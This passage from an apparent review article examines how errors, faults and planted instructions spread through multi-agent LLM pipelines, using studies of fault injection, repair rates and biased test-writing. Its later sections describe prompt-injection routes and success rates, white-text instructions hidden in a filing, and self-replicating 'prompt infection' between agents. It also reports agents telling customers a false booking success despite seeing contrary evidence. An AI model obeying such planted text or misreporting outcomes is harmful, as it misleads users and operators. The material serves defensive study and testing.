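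The multiplication assumes that the second gate is as likely to catch a figure the first gate missed as any other figure. If misses were independent, the other two gates would have caught about 48 of the roughly 85 figures the first gate missed, but they caught about five. One likely reason is that all three gates ran the same program, so a number written in a form it could not match at the first handoff was hard to match later too. Another is that some missed figures dropped out of the text. Eighty figures were never flagged, and only 56 of all the planted figures remained at the end, so at least 24 of the 80 had dropped out.

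Figures that disappear from the text also distort the rates for the later gates, because the percentages appear to be based on all 346 figures. Only 24.6 percent of the figures were still in the text when the third gate ran, so the 10.7 percent it caught were about 43 percent of those it could have caught. By the same calculation, the first gate caught about 78 percent and the second 74 percent. Errors do seem harder to catch in finished prose, but these results don't show that nearly 90 percent are unrecoverable by then.

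Singh and Pawar advise teams to pay for the first gate before any other and consider the third a poor investment when money is short. The first gate flagged 261 of the 266 figures that any gate caught, which supports this advice. But 70.2 percent of the planted figures were still in the analyst's text after the first gate, perhaps because the analyst repeated a wrong figure along with its correction. The share fell to 24.6 percent only after the second gate. Singh and Pawar did not run the first gate alone, so it is unclear whether the second was needed.

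An early check against the source remains the best-supported advice here. The three gates together added only about 0.9 seconds to each run. It is unknown how well the check works on errors below 5 percent, because Singh and Pawar planted none that small. A gate with a tolerance of 2 percent would pass errors smaller than that by design.

### How often later agents repair or break an answer

An analyst without the filing can rarely correct a wrong revenue figure. In Barrak's chains of planner, executor and critic, by contrast, every agent could see the original question, so it could try to solve it from scratch. Barrak planted no errors and studied only those the models made themselves.

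The test set had 673 multiple-choice questions: 127 on programming, 283 on logic and 263 on standardised exams from the AGIEval benchmark. The executor also saw the planner's answer, and the critic saw both earlier answers. Barrak tested eight combinations of GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model from Anthropic and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the three roles, including three that used the same model for every role and five that mixed models.

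Each combination ran in a simple version, which passed on the question and the current answer, and in an "accountable" version with defined roles and a structured handoff. The largest difference was on the programming questions, where three Claude agents scored 61.4 percent in the simple version and 97.6 percent in the accountable one. Barrak credits the structured handoff, but most of the gain must come from something at the first stage, such as the wording of the prompt or the form of the answer. The Claude planners in the accountable chains were already right on 96.1 percent of these questions before any handoff, while the same model answering alone in a separate baseline test got 53.5 percent.

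The records of each stage are more useful than the headline result. Barrak reports repair rates of 10.01 percent for the Claude executor, 2.28 percent for GPT-4o and 1.27 percent for Gemini. These are shares of all questions the executor handled, including those the planner had already answered correctly, so an executor that follows a weak planner has more errors to repair and gets a higher rate.

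Barrak's other figures make it possible to convert the rates to counts. The table of rates is labelled as covering all experiments, but its percentages fit whole numbers of questions only for the AGIEval set, where 10.01 percent is 79 of 789. Across the eight chains, the planners gave 377 wrong answers out of 2,104. Executors corrected 101 of these and made 11 right answers wrong, which left 287 wrong. Critics corrected 78 and made 19 right answers wrong, which left 228, exactly the number implied by the final accuracies.

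| Model and role | Wrong answers received | Repaired | Right answers received | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, executor | about 161 | 79 (49%) | about 628 | 2 (0.3%) |
| Gemini, executor | about 74 | 10 (14%) | about 715 | 2 (0.3%) |
| GPT-4o, executor | about 142 | 12 (8%) | about 384 | 7 (1.8%) |
| GPT-4o, critic | 134 | 41 (31%) | 655 | 7 (1.1%) |
| Gemini, critic | 85 | 21 (25%) | 704 | 2 (0.3%) |
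| Claude, critic | 68 | 16 (24%) | 458 | 10 (2.2%) |

The executor rows are approximate because they use each planner's average error rate over several chains. Claude still comes out as the best executor, but its lead over Gemini is smaller than the published rates suggest. Even so, the comparison isn't quite fair to Gemini, because its executor reviewed answers from a Gemini planner in two of its three chains, and a model that gets a question wrong once may well do so again. Giving every executor the same wrong answers would settle which is best.

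### What repair and harm do over six stages

Two rates are enough for a simple forecast. Let c(k) be the share of runs that are correct after stage k. Let h be the chance that the next agent spoils a correct result, and r the chance that it repairs a wrong one. Then

c(k+1) = c(k)(1 − h) + (1 − c(k))r.

The first term is the share of results that were right and stayed right, and the second is the share that were wrong and that the agent repaired. Suppose the first agent is right 95 percent of the time, with h = 5 percent and r = 30 percent. Accuracy after the second stage is then 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.30, or 91.8 percent. It falls to 89.6, 88.3, 87.4 and 86.8 percent over stages three to six. Without repair, accuracy after stage six would be 73.5 percent, as in the product rule.

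The decline slows because each stage has more wrong results to repair. In a very long chain, accuracy settles at r / (r + h), which is 85.7 percent here, whatever the starting accuracy. Adding an agent raises accuracy only if it repairs more results than it spoils, which requires (1 − c) × r > c × h. At a 95 percent success rate, the next agent repairs 1.5 percent of all runs and spoils 4.75 percent, so a team would do better to leave it out unless the task needs its work.

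Barrak's counts are much more favourable. Across the two later roles combined, the agents corrected 179 of 664 wrong answers (27 percent) and made 30 of 3,544 right answers wrong (0.85 percent). At these rates, a six-stage chain that started at the planners' average accuracy of 82.1 percent would end at 94.0 percent. One that started at 95 percent would end at 96.6 percent.

The repair rate in the hypothetical example was about right for these questions, but the harm rate was nearly six times too high. Neither of Barrak's rates applies to the financial pipeline. An analyst who writes a page of ratios has many more chances to spoil a right answer than an agent that picks one of a few letters. Repair is also easier when an agent can see the whole problem. If a later agent has no access to the source, r for a misread figure is close to zero and the forecast reduces to simple multiplication.

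The recursion also assumes that all wrong answers are equally easy to repair. Agents probably repair the easy ones first, so later agents face harder ones and r falls. The forecast of 94.0 percent is therefore probably too high. Barrak's chains stopped at three stages, so no measurement can confirm the forecast.

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) takes a similar but more detailed approach. Its model, REPA, measures how each agent responds to errors and combines the results to predict how errors spread through the system. The paper's experiments support relative predictions, such as which of two workflows spreads errors more, and that is often all a designer needs. There is still no general formula for how success falls as the number of stages grows. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) reviews earlier studies of error propagation and notes that none of them provides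 one.

### Checkers that inherit the error

The repair rate depends on what the checking agent has already read. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) studies this in a common setup where a model writes a program and then writes tests for it.

Five models, including GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrote ten solutions to each task in three sets of Python problems. The researchers kept solutions that ran without crashing but gave wrong results, and discarded any that failed more than half of the reference tests because those faults were too easy to find. For each task, they then chose the remaining program whose fault was hardest to find. A model then wrote tests, and a test counted as detecting the fault only if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

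Tests detected about 25 percent of the faults when a model wrote them from the task description alone, in a fresh session, but about 14 percent when it wrote them later in the conversation that had produced the faulty code. The difference was statistically significant for all five models and ranged from 7.9 to 17.7 percentage points.

Further comparisons suggest that the code is the cause. Giving a model both the description and the faulty code in a fresh session lowered detection by 9 to 18 points compared with giving it the description alone. Giving it only the code made little further difference. Once the model sees the code, it appears to rely mostly on it and write tests that expect whatever the code does. For example, if a function leaves out the last item of a list, the model would write a test that expects that item to be missing.

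The usual remedies did not help much. Konstantinou and colleagues asked the models to summarise the code first, to reason step by step, or to question their own tests and revise them. All three methods did worse than working from the description alone, for every model. With self-questioning, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests, compared with 4,374 from the description alone, but the larger set found fewer faults. Deliberately vague descriptions also gave better results than the code.

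Ordinary coverage figures would not have revealed the problem, because the tests executed more than 90 percent of the program's lines in nearly all the arrangements, and this percentage had no consistent link to the number of faults found. Tests written from the description often exercised the faulty behaviour less than the others did, yet they detected more faults. Konstantinou and colleagues infer from the pattern of results that this was because these tests more often expected the right result, but they did not check the expected results directly.

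The 25 percent isn't a reliable estimate of the typical detection rate, because the study selected faults that were hard to find. The study also included only faulty programs, so it doesn't show whether seeing correct code would have helped, and it didn't test whether a different model would avoid the bias. The results do support having the testing agent write its tests from the original request before it sees the code, which is a small change to a pipeline. In the financial pipeline, a reviewer would similarly take the main figures from the filing before opening the draft.

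Choosing a stronger model may not remove the problem. GPT-5 mini, which reasoned before answering, lost about as much as DeepSeek V4 Flash, which did not. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that larger models make it worse. It reports that large models agreed almost completely and corrected hardly any errors, while small models stayed more independent, possibly because a more capable model argues more persuasively for a wrong answer. The effect is not universal, since Barrak's critic agents repaired about a quarter of the wrong answers they received.

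### Chains compared with agents working in parallel

In a chain, an error reaches every agent after the one that made it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tracked this by placing a marked error in the first agent's instructions and counting the agents that had adopted it after each message. In chains built with LangChain and MetaGPT, the share of agents that had adopted the error rose in steps as the message reached one agent after another. In the paper's model, an agent that receives messages from several others is more likely to adopt an error each time it is repeated. A chain that passes on the full conversation may have the same weakness, because its last agent can read the error three times, from three different agents.

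Agents that work in parallel do not read each other's output, so they cannot mislead each other, but their errors can still enter the final result when their answers are combined. If all of them answer the same question, a vote can outweigh one mistake. More often, each agent handles a different part of the task. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* points out that this leaves no redundancy, so the whole is right only if every part is.

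The most detailed comparison is in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). They tested a single agent and four arrangements of several agents on six benchmarks, with the same token budget for each, in 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. In the "independent" arrangement, the agents work alone and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In the "centralised" arrangement, a lead agent assigns the work and checks the results. The paper reports that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised agents by a factor of 4.4.

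The figure of 17.2 cannot mean 17.2 times as many failed tasks, because the single agent failed 53.4 percent of the time, and 17.2 times that is more than 900 percent. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives a limit that also rules out this reading. If n agents fail independently and at the same rate, and one failure spoils the result, the system fails at most n times as often as a single agent. The main comparison used no more than four agents, so the limit would be four times. *Biological Motifs* nevertheless quotes both 17.2 and 4.4 when discussing this limit.

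Kim and colleagues define two measures. The 17.2 and 4.4 are "trace-level" factors, estimated from the tokens in the execution traces to measure "how much extra computational work arises from inter-agent coordination failures". This definition suits independent agents poorly, since they do not coordinate and the paper records no coordination failures for them. The "task-level" factor divides the group's failure rate by the single agent's, and the paper puts it at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates give a factor of 1.18 for independent agents (a 63.0 percent failure rate against 53.4 percent for the single agent) and 1.01 for centralised ones.

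A separate count of factual errors supports the same conclusion. Errors rose by 4.6 percent with independent agents and fell by an average of 22.7 percent in the arrangements where agents or a lead agent checked the work. When Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 260 results, the trace-level factor had no significant effect of its own on success (p = 0.658). The figure of 17.2 is the wrong estimate of how much worse an unchecked system will perform.

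Kim and colleagues did not test a fixed chain of agents, but their closest evidence comes from PlanCraft, a set of Minecraft crafting tasks in which each step depends on the one before. The single agent completed 56.8 percent of the tasks, while the four group arrangements completed between 17.0 and 34.6 percent. In one example, a lead agent assigned three agents to make a wall, with one looking up the recipe, one checking the inventory and one crafting, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. On financial analysis, where different agents can study revenue, costs and the market separately, the centralised group raised success from 34.9 to 63.1 percent.

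The PlanCraft result is a reason to avoid dividing a task whose steps depend closely on each other, but it does not measure how errors spread. Kim and colleagues attribute much of the loss to messages between agents, which use up tokens from a fixed budget and leave fewer for the task.

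## Experiments that break messages, tools or model calls

Inserting a false figure tests the agents but not the software that connects them, which also fails in working systems. A message can arrive late or lose half its content, a tool can return an error page, and a model's reply can stop in mid-sentence. Netflix regularly caused such faults on purpose in its live services, a practice engineers now call chaos engineering. Gupta presented ReliabilityBench as the first systematic use of chaos engineering on LLM agents, and several larger studies have followed.

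### Breaking one handoff, step by step

The tester first chooses an interface, which is a point where text passes from one part of the system to another. In the financial pipeline, this could be the handoff from researcher to analyst. A small program intercepts the researcher's text before the analyst reads it, so the tester doesn't have to change either agent's prompt or model.

The tester then chooses a fault. For example, the program might delete every figure for the previous year. The analyst can still easily read the remaining list of revenue, costs and profit, but cannot use it to compute a year-on-year change.

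The tester now runs the same filings with the fault and without it. Suppose there are 100 filings with three runs of each, and the pipeline produces 270 correct reports out of 300 when nothing is broken. In the matching runs with the fault, only 90 of those 270 reports are still correct. The loss is 180/270, or 67 percent. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, call this the clean-conditional loss:

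L = (faulted runs that fail although the matching clean run succeeded) / (all faulted runs whose matching clean run succeeded).

The measure leaves out the 30 runs that failed with no fault injected, but chance failures can still affect it. If the pipeline succeeds nine times in ten on any filing, a second set of clean runs would fail on about 27 of the remaining 270, and the measure would show a 10 percent loss with no fault at all. Comparing clean runs with one another measures this background loss.

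The effects of delays are especially easy to misread. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) delayed one message by one second in ChatDev, a group of agents that write software. Runs took 59.2 seconds longer on average, but the median increase was 6.6 seconds. A few very slow runs must account for much of the average increase, and some of them might have been slow without the delay.

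The tester also has to confirm that the fault occurred. If the researcher agent crashes before it writes anything, there is no handoff to break. In Zhou and colleagues' main experiment, 318 of 16,200 scheduled faults never reached their target, and the team excluded those runs. Clean runs should pass through the same intercepting program, in case the program itself causes problems. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes an injector with a "null" fault for this purpose, which forwards every tool reply unchanged.

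### What can go wrong with a message

Zhou and colleagues collected 57 descriptions of faults and their effects from 31 communication standards and earlier studies, and merged them into 29 categories. They separate the cause, such as a lost network packet, from what the receiving agent sees, and both from what happens in the workflow afterwards. There are seven families of fault that an agent can see:

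| What the receiving agent sees | Example at the handoff to the analyst |
|---|---|
| Late message | The researcher's text arrives after the analyst's time limit |
| Missing message | The text never arrives |
| Changed meaning | Another company's figures arrive under this company's name |
| Unreadable or incomplete message | The previous year's figures are gone |
| Repeated message | The same text arrives twice and the analyst does the work twice |
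| Old or out-of-order message | Last year's version of the text arrives |
| Wrong structure | A phrase stands where the analyst's program expects a number |

The separation matters because one cause can have several effects. In 3,600 runs with faults in the underlying network, a fixed delay led to a late message in 58.3 percent of cases and a timeout in the rest. In 36.0 percent of the 3,600 runs, the researchers recorded no effect on the message. Corrupted packets never led an agent to accept corrupted text. Network software detects and repairs many such errors, so testers who want to know how agents handle corrupted text should change the text directly.

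### How much damage the faults did

For the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues built three arrangements of agents in AutoGen. In the "sequential" one, a planner passes a task to a worker, the worker passes its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the final decision. The "flat" one has the same chain, but the worker also sends its evidence straight to the decision agent. In the "hierarchical" one, a supervisor assigns the task to the worker, then checks the evidence and decides.

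The 100 tasks involved online shopping, website administration, a discussion forum, software repair and office work. Each task was run three times for every combination of three models, three agent arrangements and seven conditions (one clean and six with a fault), for a total of 18,900 runs. The fault reached its target in 15,882 runs, and 80.2 percent of those failed. The flat arrangement succeeded in 53.0 percent of faulted runs, compared with 3.3 percent for the sequential arrangement and 3.2 percent for the hierarchical one.

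These averages depend heavily on where the researchers placed the faults. Five of the six faults affected the worker's evidence on its way to the next agent, which is the link that the extra branch bypasses. When a fault occurred earlier, before the worker had produced its evidence, the flat arrangement's success rate differed from the others' by less than 0.7 percentage points. The result is good evidence that a second route around a weak link helps, but it doesn't mean that adding one would make a pipeline sixteen times as likely to survive an ordinary fault.

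On tasks that required evidence, a run could fail even if its answer was right, so the 3.3 percent is not the share of correct answers. In one forum task, the worker's message lost three required fields, the verifier accepted it anyway, and the final answer matched the expected one. Zhou and colleagues counted the run as a failure because the evidence was incomplete.

No stage was always the most vulnerable. In the sequential arrangement running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, website administration tasks succeeded 90.7 percent of the time after losing a request to the worker, 72.2 percent after losing a tool result, and never after losing the final evidence. The worker in these tasks used its tools in a loop, so it often fetched a lost result again. Zhou and colleagues checked 110 runs with a lost tool result in the sequential and hierarchical arrangements. A later result arrived in 82 of them, and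 74 of those runs succeeded. The 28 runs in which no later result arrived all failed. The forum, software and office tasks had no such second attempt, and every run that lost either the request or the tool result failed.

The most harmful type of fault changed with the task too. Even in the flat arrangement, changing the meaning of the evidence ruined 99.6 percent of the shopping runs but only 3.1 percent of the software runs. Removing part of the evidence ruined 53.0 percent of the shopping runs and 100 percent of the software runs, because the software tasks needed explicit evidence for the final decision. A team can't apply a ranking of faults from one application to another.

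In 1,408 matched cases, switching models fixed at most 4.5 percent of the failures, while switching to the flat arrangement fixed 19.3 to 27.0 percent.

An arrangement's name alone doesn't predict much about how well it withstands faults. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made some agents produce mistakes and found that a hierarchical structure lost the least performance, 5.5 percent, compared with 10.5 and 23.7 percent for two other structures. But in their hierarchy, two subordinate agents exchanged messages in both directions, which gave them a chance to correct each other. The supervisor in the 2026 experiment had only one worker, connected by a single link, and when that link failed, no other agent had the evidence.

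### Faults that raise no alarm

A crash is often easier to deal with than a wrong report that looks normal. Zhou and colleagues counted a failure as silent if the fault caused no immediate rejection or stop and the run failed later. Of the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 1,722 (20.7 percent) were silent. About a third of all failures lacked complete records, so the overall share could be different.

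| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the evidence missing | 76.2% |
| Evidence changed in meaning | 26.3% |
| Old message delivered again | 10.0% |
| Request to the worker lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost entirely | 0% |
| Evidence past its deadline | 0% |

The average of 20.7 percent mainly reflects how often the researchers chose each fault, so the rows for individual faults are much more useful. An agent usually carries on after receiving two-thirds of a message, whereas one left waiting for a message that never arrives shows an obvious symptom.

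Tests of single agents with faulty tools gave similar results. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent configurations on twelve kinds of faulty tool reply, running each kind ten times per configuration. The agents passed an average of 9.2 trials out of ten when the tool itself malfunctioned, but only about 4.8 when it returned poor data.

The extra branch in the flat arrangement barely reduced silent failures, which occurred in 17.6 percent of matched sequential runs and 16.6 percent of flat ones. Because the flat arrangement had far fewer failures overall, silent ones made up 51.6 percent of its failures, compared with 18.6 percent in the sequential arrangement. A team that adds redundancy may therefore see fewer failures but find a larger share of them hard to notice.

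### What the protections recovered

Zhou and colleagues then tested two protections in 1,098 runs. The first resends lost messages and ignores duplicates. The second checks whether the evidence contains what the task requires and, if it doesn't, fetches the evidence again from the source. Of 106 failures without protection, resending fixed 72 and checking the evidence fixed the other 34, with no overlap. With both in place, every run succeeded under all five faults tested.

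Full recovery required the repeat delivery to arrive undamaged. In a follow-up on the sequential arrangement, when a fault corrupted only the first delivery, all 18 runs failed without protection and all 18 succeeded with it. When the fault also corrupted the repeat deliveries, all 18 runs failed even with protection. On a set of forum tasks, protection raised success from 44.4 to 77.8 percent when evidence was incomplete, the same rate as with no fault.

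The second protection is a gate that checks text against a list of required contents. In the financial pipeline, if the researcher's text didn't give both years for each figure, the gate could have the researcher reopen the filing, since forwarding the same text would only repeat the omission. Fetching evidence only after a failed check, instead of every time, saved two network requests per clean run, about 13 to 15 percent of the total.

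Gates also revealed errors that an end-to-end test would have missed. In one follow-up, all unprotected runs with faults in the flat arrangement ended successfully, but an agent had accepted wrong evidence in 97.2 percent of them.

### Faults in prompts, outputs and model replies

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) injects a wider range of faults into multi-agent systems. It introduces 15 types of fault by rewriting an agent's prompt before the run, changing an agent's output on its way to another agent or a tool, or altering the routing of messages. One fault makes a plan depend on a tool that doesn't exist, and another gives one agent two conflicting roles. A second model, GPT-5-mini, writes the faults that have to sound plausible.

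Jia and colleagues took the tasks that a system solved without a fault and measured what share it still solved with one. They tested three systems. MetaGPT writes code in a fixed sequence of roles. Table-Critic answers questions about tables and has a judge that can send answers back for correction. In Camel, two agents work through online shopping tasks. The researchers ran each system once for each pair of task and fault on GPT-5, and did the same on DeepSeek-V3.

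When given an unworkable plan, MetaGPT solved 43.8 percent of its tasks on DeepSeek-V3 and 55.9 percent on GPT-5, while Table-Critic solved more than 89 percent on either model. The claim that designs with a correction loop neutralise over 40 percent of the faults that defeat a linear workflow is based on this gap. Table-Critic's loop could explain the gap, but so could the difference in tasks, because MetaGPT wrote programs and Table-Critic answered questions about tables. A fair test would add a loop to MetaGPT and repeat the same programming tasks.

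The clearest result about models came from a fault called Blind Trust, which tells an agent to accept another agent's output without checking it and then puts errors into that output. MetaGPT solved no tasks under this fault. Table-Critic kept 70.6 percent of its tasks on DeepSeek-V3 but only 6.3 percent on GPT-5, the stronger model, because GPT-5 followed the bad instruction more closely. A developer who writes "use the researcher's figures as given" in the analyst's prompt accidentally creates a mild version of the same fault.

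Jia and colleagues call communication faults the least destructive kind because MetaGPT kept more than 93 percent of its tasks. Their faults repeated, looped or misdirected whole messages, and MetaGPT has ordinary code that filters out duplicates and messages meant for other agents. Such a filter cannot restore missing content, so their finding is consistent with the results for lost and incomplete messages.

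AgentChaos, a tool by Tan, Sun and colleagues, works one level lower, intercepting the traffic between an agent and the service that runs its model and changing the model's reply. Its 65 configurations are built mainly from six faults: server errors, timeouts, empty replies, truncated replies, garbled characters and the wrong format. Each fault can occur once, three times in a row, on a random 30 percent of calls, or on every call. In a pipeline, the model's reply is often the next agent's input, so truncating the reply also truncates that input.

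On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the average fault lowered the MapCoder pipeline's success rate by 46 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. Three other multi-agent systems lost between 15 and 25 points. A single agent with tools lost 0.87 points, but on a different benchmark, so this doesn't show that a single agent withstands faults better than a pipeline.

MapCoder was the worst of the four systems on all four models, but the order of the other three changed. EvoMAC, which improves its agents over several rounds, lost the least on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the most of the three on each of the other models. These results only partly support the claim by Tan and colleagues that the ranking was identical on every model and that the architecture therefore determines robustness. The finding about truncation is probably more useful to a tester. Truncation caused the largest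 drop in success of any fault, and attempts to identify it as the cause were right only 4.3 percent of the time.

ReliabilityBench combines faults in an agent's tools with reworded requests and repeated runs. It tests one agent at a time, so the results don't show how a fault passes from one agent to the next. The table gives the main differences.

| Study | Where the fault enters | What it tests | What it measures |
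|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Messages between agents | Three arrangements of several agents | Failures compared with matching clean runs |
| Jia and colleagues | Prompts, agents' outputs and message routing | Three systems of several agents | Share of solved tasks still solved |
| AgentChaos | Replies from the model service | Four systems of several agents and one single agent | Drop in success rate |
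| Gupta | Tools | Single agents | Success over repeats, rewordings and faults |
| *AgentCheck* | Tool replies | Single agents | Trials passed for each fault |

### Whether the agent had seen the contrary evidence

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that when an agent repeats an injected error, it often doesn't follow that the agent ignored evidence it should have used. In one test, an agent asks an airline's booking tool to change a flight. The tool reports success but leaves the reservation unchanged. One agent tells the customer that the flight has changed and only then checks the reservation. Another checks first, sees the old flight and still tells the customer that it has changed. Only the second agent disregarded evidence, because the first had not yet checked the reservation when it made the same false statement.

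He and colleagues ran 1,191 such tests on single agents that handle shop orders and airline bookings, using five models. In every test case the agent could have found the contrary evidence before it used the false fact. They recorded whether it did, and whether it went on to treat the false fact as true. For the booking fault, their figures from the first run of each case give these counts:

| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Runs in which it relied on the false success message |
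|---|---|---|
| Before using the message | 57 | 17 |
| Afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

The agents relied on the false message in 101 of 141 runs (72 percent), but in only 17 of the 57 runs (30 percent) where they had first seen the evidence. He and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove that seeing the evidence prevented errors, because an agent that checks its work may also be more careful in general.

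The models differed greatly in whether they checked the reservation. GPT-5.6 Luna checked it first in all 29 of its runs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro never checked it in 30. Small changes to the interface also mattered. In a paired experiment, removing a cue to read the reservation back raised reliance on the false message from 76 of 115 runs to all 115. The same model on the same case sometimes retrieved the evidence in time in one run but not in another.

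A different fault gave a much clearer example of agents disregarding evidence. It replaced a trip's return date with an earlier one that the outbound date in the same tool reply contradicted. The agents used the false date in all 149 runs.

Based on these results, He and colleagues recommend reconstructing what the agent had seen and when in each run, and calculating the rate for each claim only over the runs to which it applies. "The error spread" applies to all runs, but "the agent ignored the evidence" applies only to those in which the evidence came first. They also advise reporting prevention, later correction and repair separately. Of the 27 agents that saw the reservation too late, 26 had stopped making the false claim by the end, but the customer had already heard it.

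Finally, they recommend checking any automatic judge against human judgments of whether the agent relied on the error and where it first did so. The best judge they tried on the full set found the exact step in only 51 percent of the runs with an error. Another judge was wrong about 16 of the 20 agents that had not relied on the injected fact.

The same question arises at every stage of a pipeline, but here the developer decides what each agent can see. The analyst in the financial pipeline never sees the filing, so if it repeats an altered revenue figure, the test shows that the error spread but doesn't measure the analyst's judgement. If the analyst receives both a figure and a gate's correction and still uses the uncorrected figure, the test shows that it failed to use evidence.

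### How often the faults occur, and which ones are missing

Like experiments with planted figures, these measure what happens after a fault, not how often it occurs, and a team needs both to judge how much the fault matters in use. Zhou and colleagues found that 85.5 percent of runs failed when a message lost part of its content. If that figure held for a pipeline with three handoffs, and one handoff in 10,000 lost content, the fault would spoil about 0.026 percent of reports. If one in 100 did, it would spoil about 2.5 percent. A team can't learn from the experiment which rate is closer to its own, because the researchers chose how often to break a message.

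The method also tests only faults that someone thought to include. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) injects faults such as a request sent to the wrong agent and a skipped safety check, neither of which is among the 65 AgentChaos configurations. Planted instructions need different tests, because an attacker can adapt the text to the agent that reads it. A pipeline that survives every fault on one list may still fail on a fault missing from it, such as a filing with two pages in the wrong order.

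## Experiments that follow planted instructions from agent to agent

A tester can list most message faults in advance, because a lost or truncated message looks much the same in any pipeline. A planted instruction is harder to anticipate, because it is ordinary text and its effect depends on which agent reads it. In the filing with white text on a white page, the researcher agent only copied the sentence about the company's debts, but the writer agent followed it two stages later.

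### How a handoff carries an instruction

A model receives its role, the user's request and the previous agent's message as one sequence of tokens. Labels mark where each part begins, and developers can train a model to give some parts priority. The model still has to infer whether a sentence in a filing is information to report or an instruction to follow. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025) describes a benchmark of instructions hidden in outside content such as web pages and emails. All the models tested were vulnerable, and the more capable ones followed the hidden instructions more often.

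An agent also has more reason to trust another agent than a web page. The analyst agent's job, for example, is to act on what the researcher agent sends. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) point out that planted instructions and legitimate messages reach an agent through the same text channel, and that a filter on the user's input doesn't check messages between agents. Trust between agents also depends on the setting. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that agents adopted planted text much less often when the opening prompt presented the exchange as part of a social network for agents.

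A planted instruction may affect only the agent that reads it. For example, the researcher might obey a hidden sentence and leave the debts out of its notes, without copying the sentence. An agent may also pass an instruction on, whether or not it obeys, because it treats the sentence as part of the filing. The planted text may also include an instruction for each agent to copy it into the next message. Lee and Tiwari called this "prompt infection" in 2024 and showed that such text can replicate from agent to agent like a computer virus. In a fixed pipeline, planted text can often spread without such an instruction, since the agents pass text along as part of their work.

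### Success rates by point of entry

Paul and Nandy tested 14 routes for getting a planted instruction into a system of six agents that analyses financial documents. One agent, the orchestrator, assigned tasks to the other five and combined their results. For each route they prepared 50 texts and tried them on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all released in 2024. An attempt counted as a success if the target agent did something outside its permitted scope, such as leaking data or skipping a compliance check.

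| Where the text entered | Routes | Attempts per model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | 3 | 150 | 19% |
| Tool outputs, including retrieved documents | 4 | 200 | 43% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 200 | 31% |
| The orchestrator's coordination of the others | 3 | 150 | 28% |

These rates are high partly because of how Paul and Nandy measured them. They revised texts that failed in early rounds, and for each route they report only the model with the highest success rate. If all three models had a true rate of 30 percent and each was tested 50 times, the highest of the three measured rates would average between 35 and 36 percent. The same bias affects every row, so it probably doesn't explain the gap between tool outputs and user requests. But each route had its own set of texts, and some sets may have been better written.

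The 31 percent rate for messages between agents comes mostly from tests that assume the sending agent is already under the attacker's influence. The 13 percent obtained by multiplying it by the 43 percent rate for tool outputs isn't the chance that a poisoned document affects a second agent, because an agent can obey an instruction without repeating it, or the reverse. Paul and Nandy measured whether the target misbehaved, so their rates don't show how far the text travelled.

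### How far planted content travelled through four stages

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, planted content only at the planner and followed it through a pipeline of a planner, an executor, a specialist and a validator, all running on GPT-4o mini. Five scenarios with 20 task variations each gave 100 runs without protection and 100 with each of two protections. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite judged whether each agent's output reflected the planted content. That content included false facts, preferences and writing styles as well as instructions, so the results don't give a separate rate for instructions.

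Without protection, the judge found planted content in the planner's output in 40 runs, the executor's in 47, the specialist's in 72 and the validator's in 75. Wang describes this as a 1.9-fold amplification along the pipeline. The other totals make it clearer what happened:

| Out of 100 runs | No protection | Comparison with clean outputs | Anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted content in the final output | 75 | 0 | 4 |
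| Planted content at one or more stages | 78 | 60 | 60 |
| Planted content at all four stages | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| Average number of stages affected | 2.34 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The content appeared in the output of all four stages in 39 runs, so it reached every later agent in at least 39 of the 40 runs where it appeared in the planner's output. In another 38 runs, the planner's output looked clean but a later agent's did not. These runs account for most of the increase from 40 to 75.

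This delay has several possible explanations. A preference for one programming language may rarely show in a plan, but it can show in the specialist's answer. The agents could also pass content through a shared tool registry, so it may have reached a later agent without appearing in the planner's message. Some of the difference may come from judging errors, since Wang did not check the judge against human labels. Whatever the reason, a test of the planner alone would have missed 38 of the 78 affected runs.

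The 100 runs may provide less evidence than 100 independent runs would. Wang set the temperature to zero, and in a related experiment nearly every group of five runs with the same model and content type gave the same result all five times. If the pipeline behaved similarly, the 20 variations of a scenario would provide little more evidence than a few runs. The 75 percent figure would then depend heavily on which five scenarios Wang chose.

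### Why the rate changes from one handoff to the next

*Mind Viruses* provides the most direct evidence against applying the rate measured at one handoff to all of them. Papadopoulos and colleagues added text to one agent's standing instructions, with directions to carry out an action and pass the text on. They paired this agent with clean agents, let each pair exchange messages, and then erased everything except the agents' files. They then paired each newly infected agent with more clean agents. An agent counted as infected if its files contained both the planted content and directions likely to make it spread the text in its next session.

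The researchers had selected these texts because they spread well in earlier trials, so the rates are not typical of planted text in general.

| Agent trying to spread the text | Infected the next agent | Did not pass it on | Next agent did not adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
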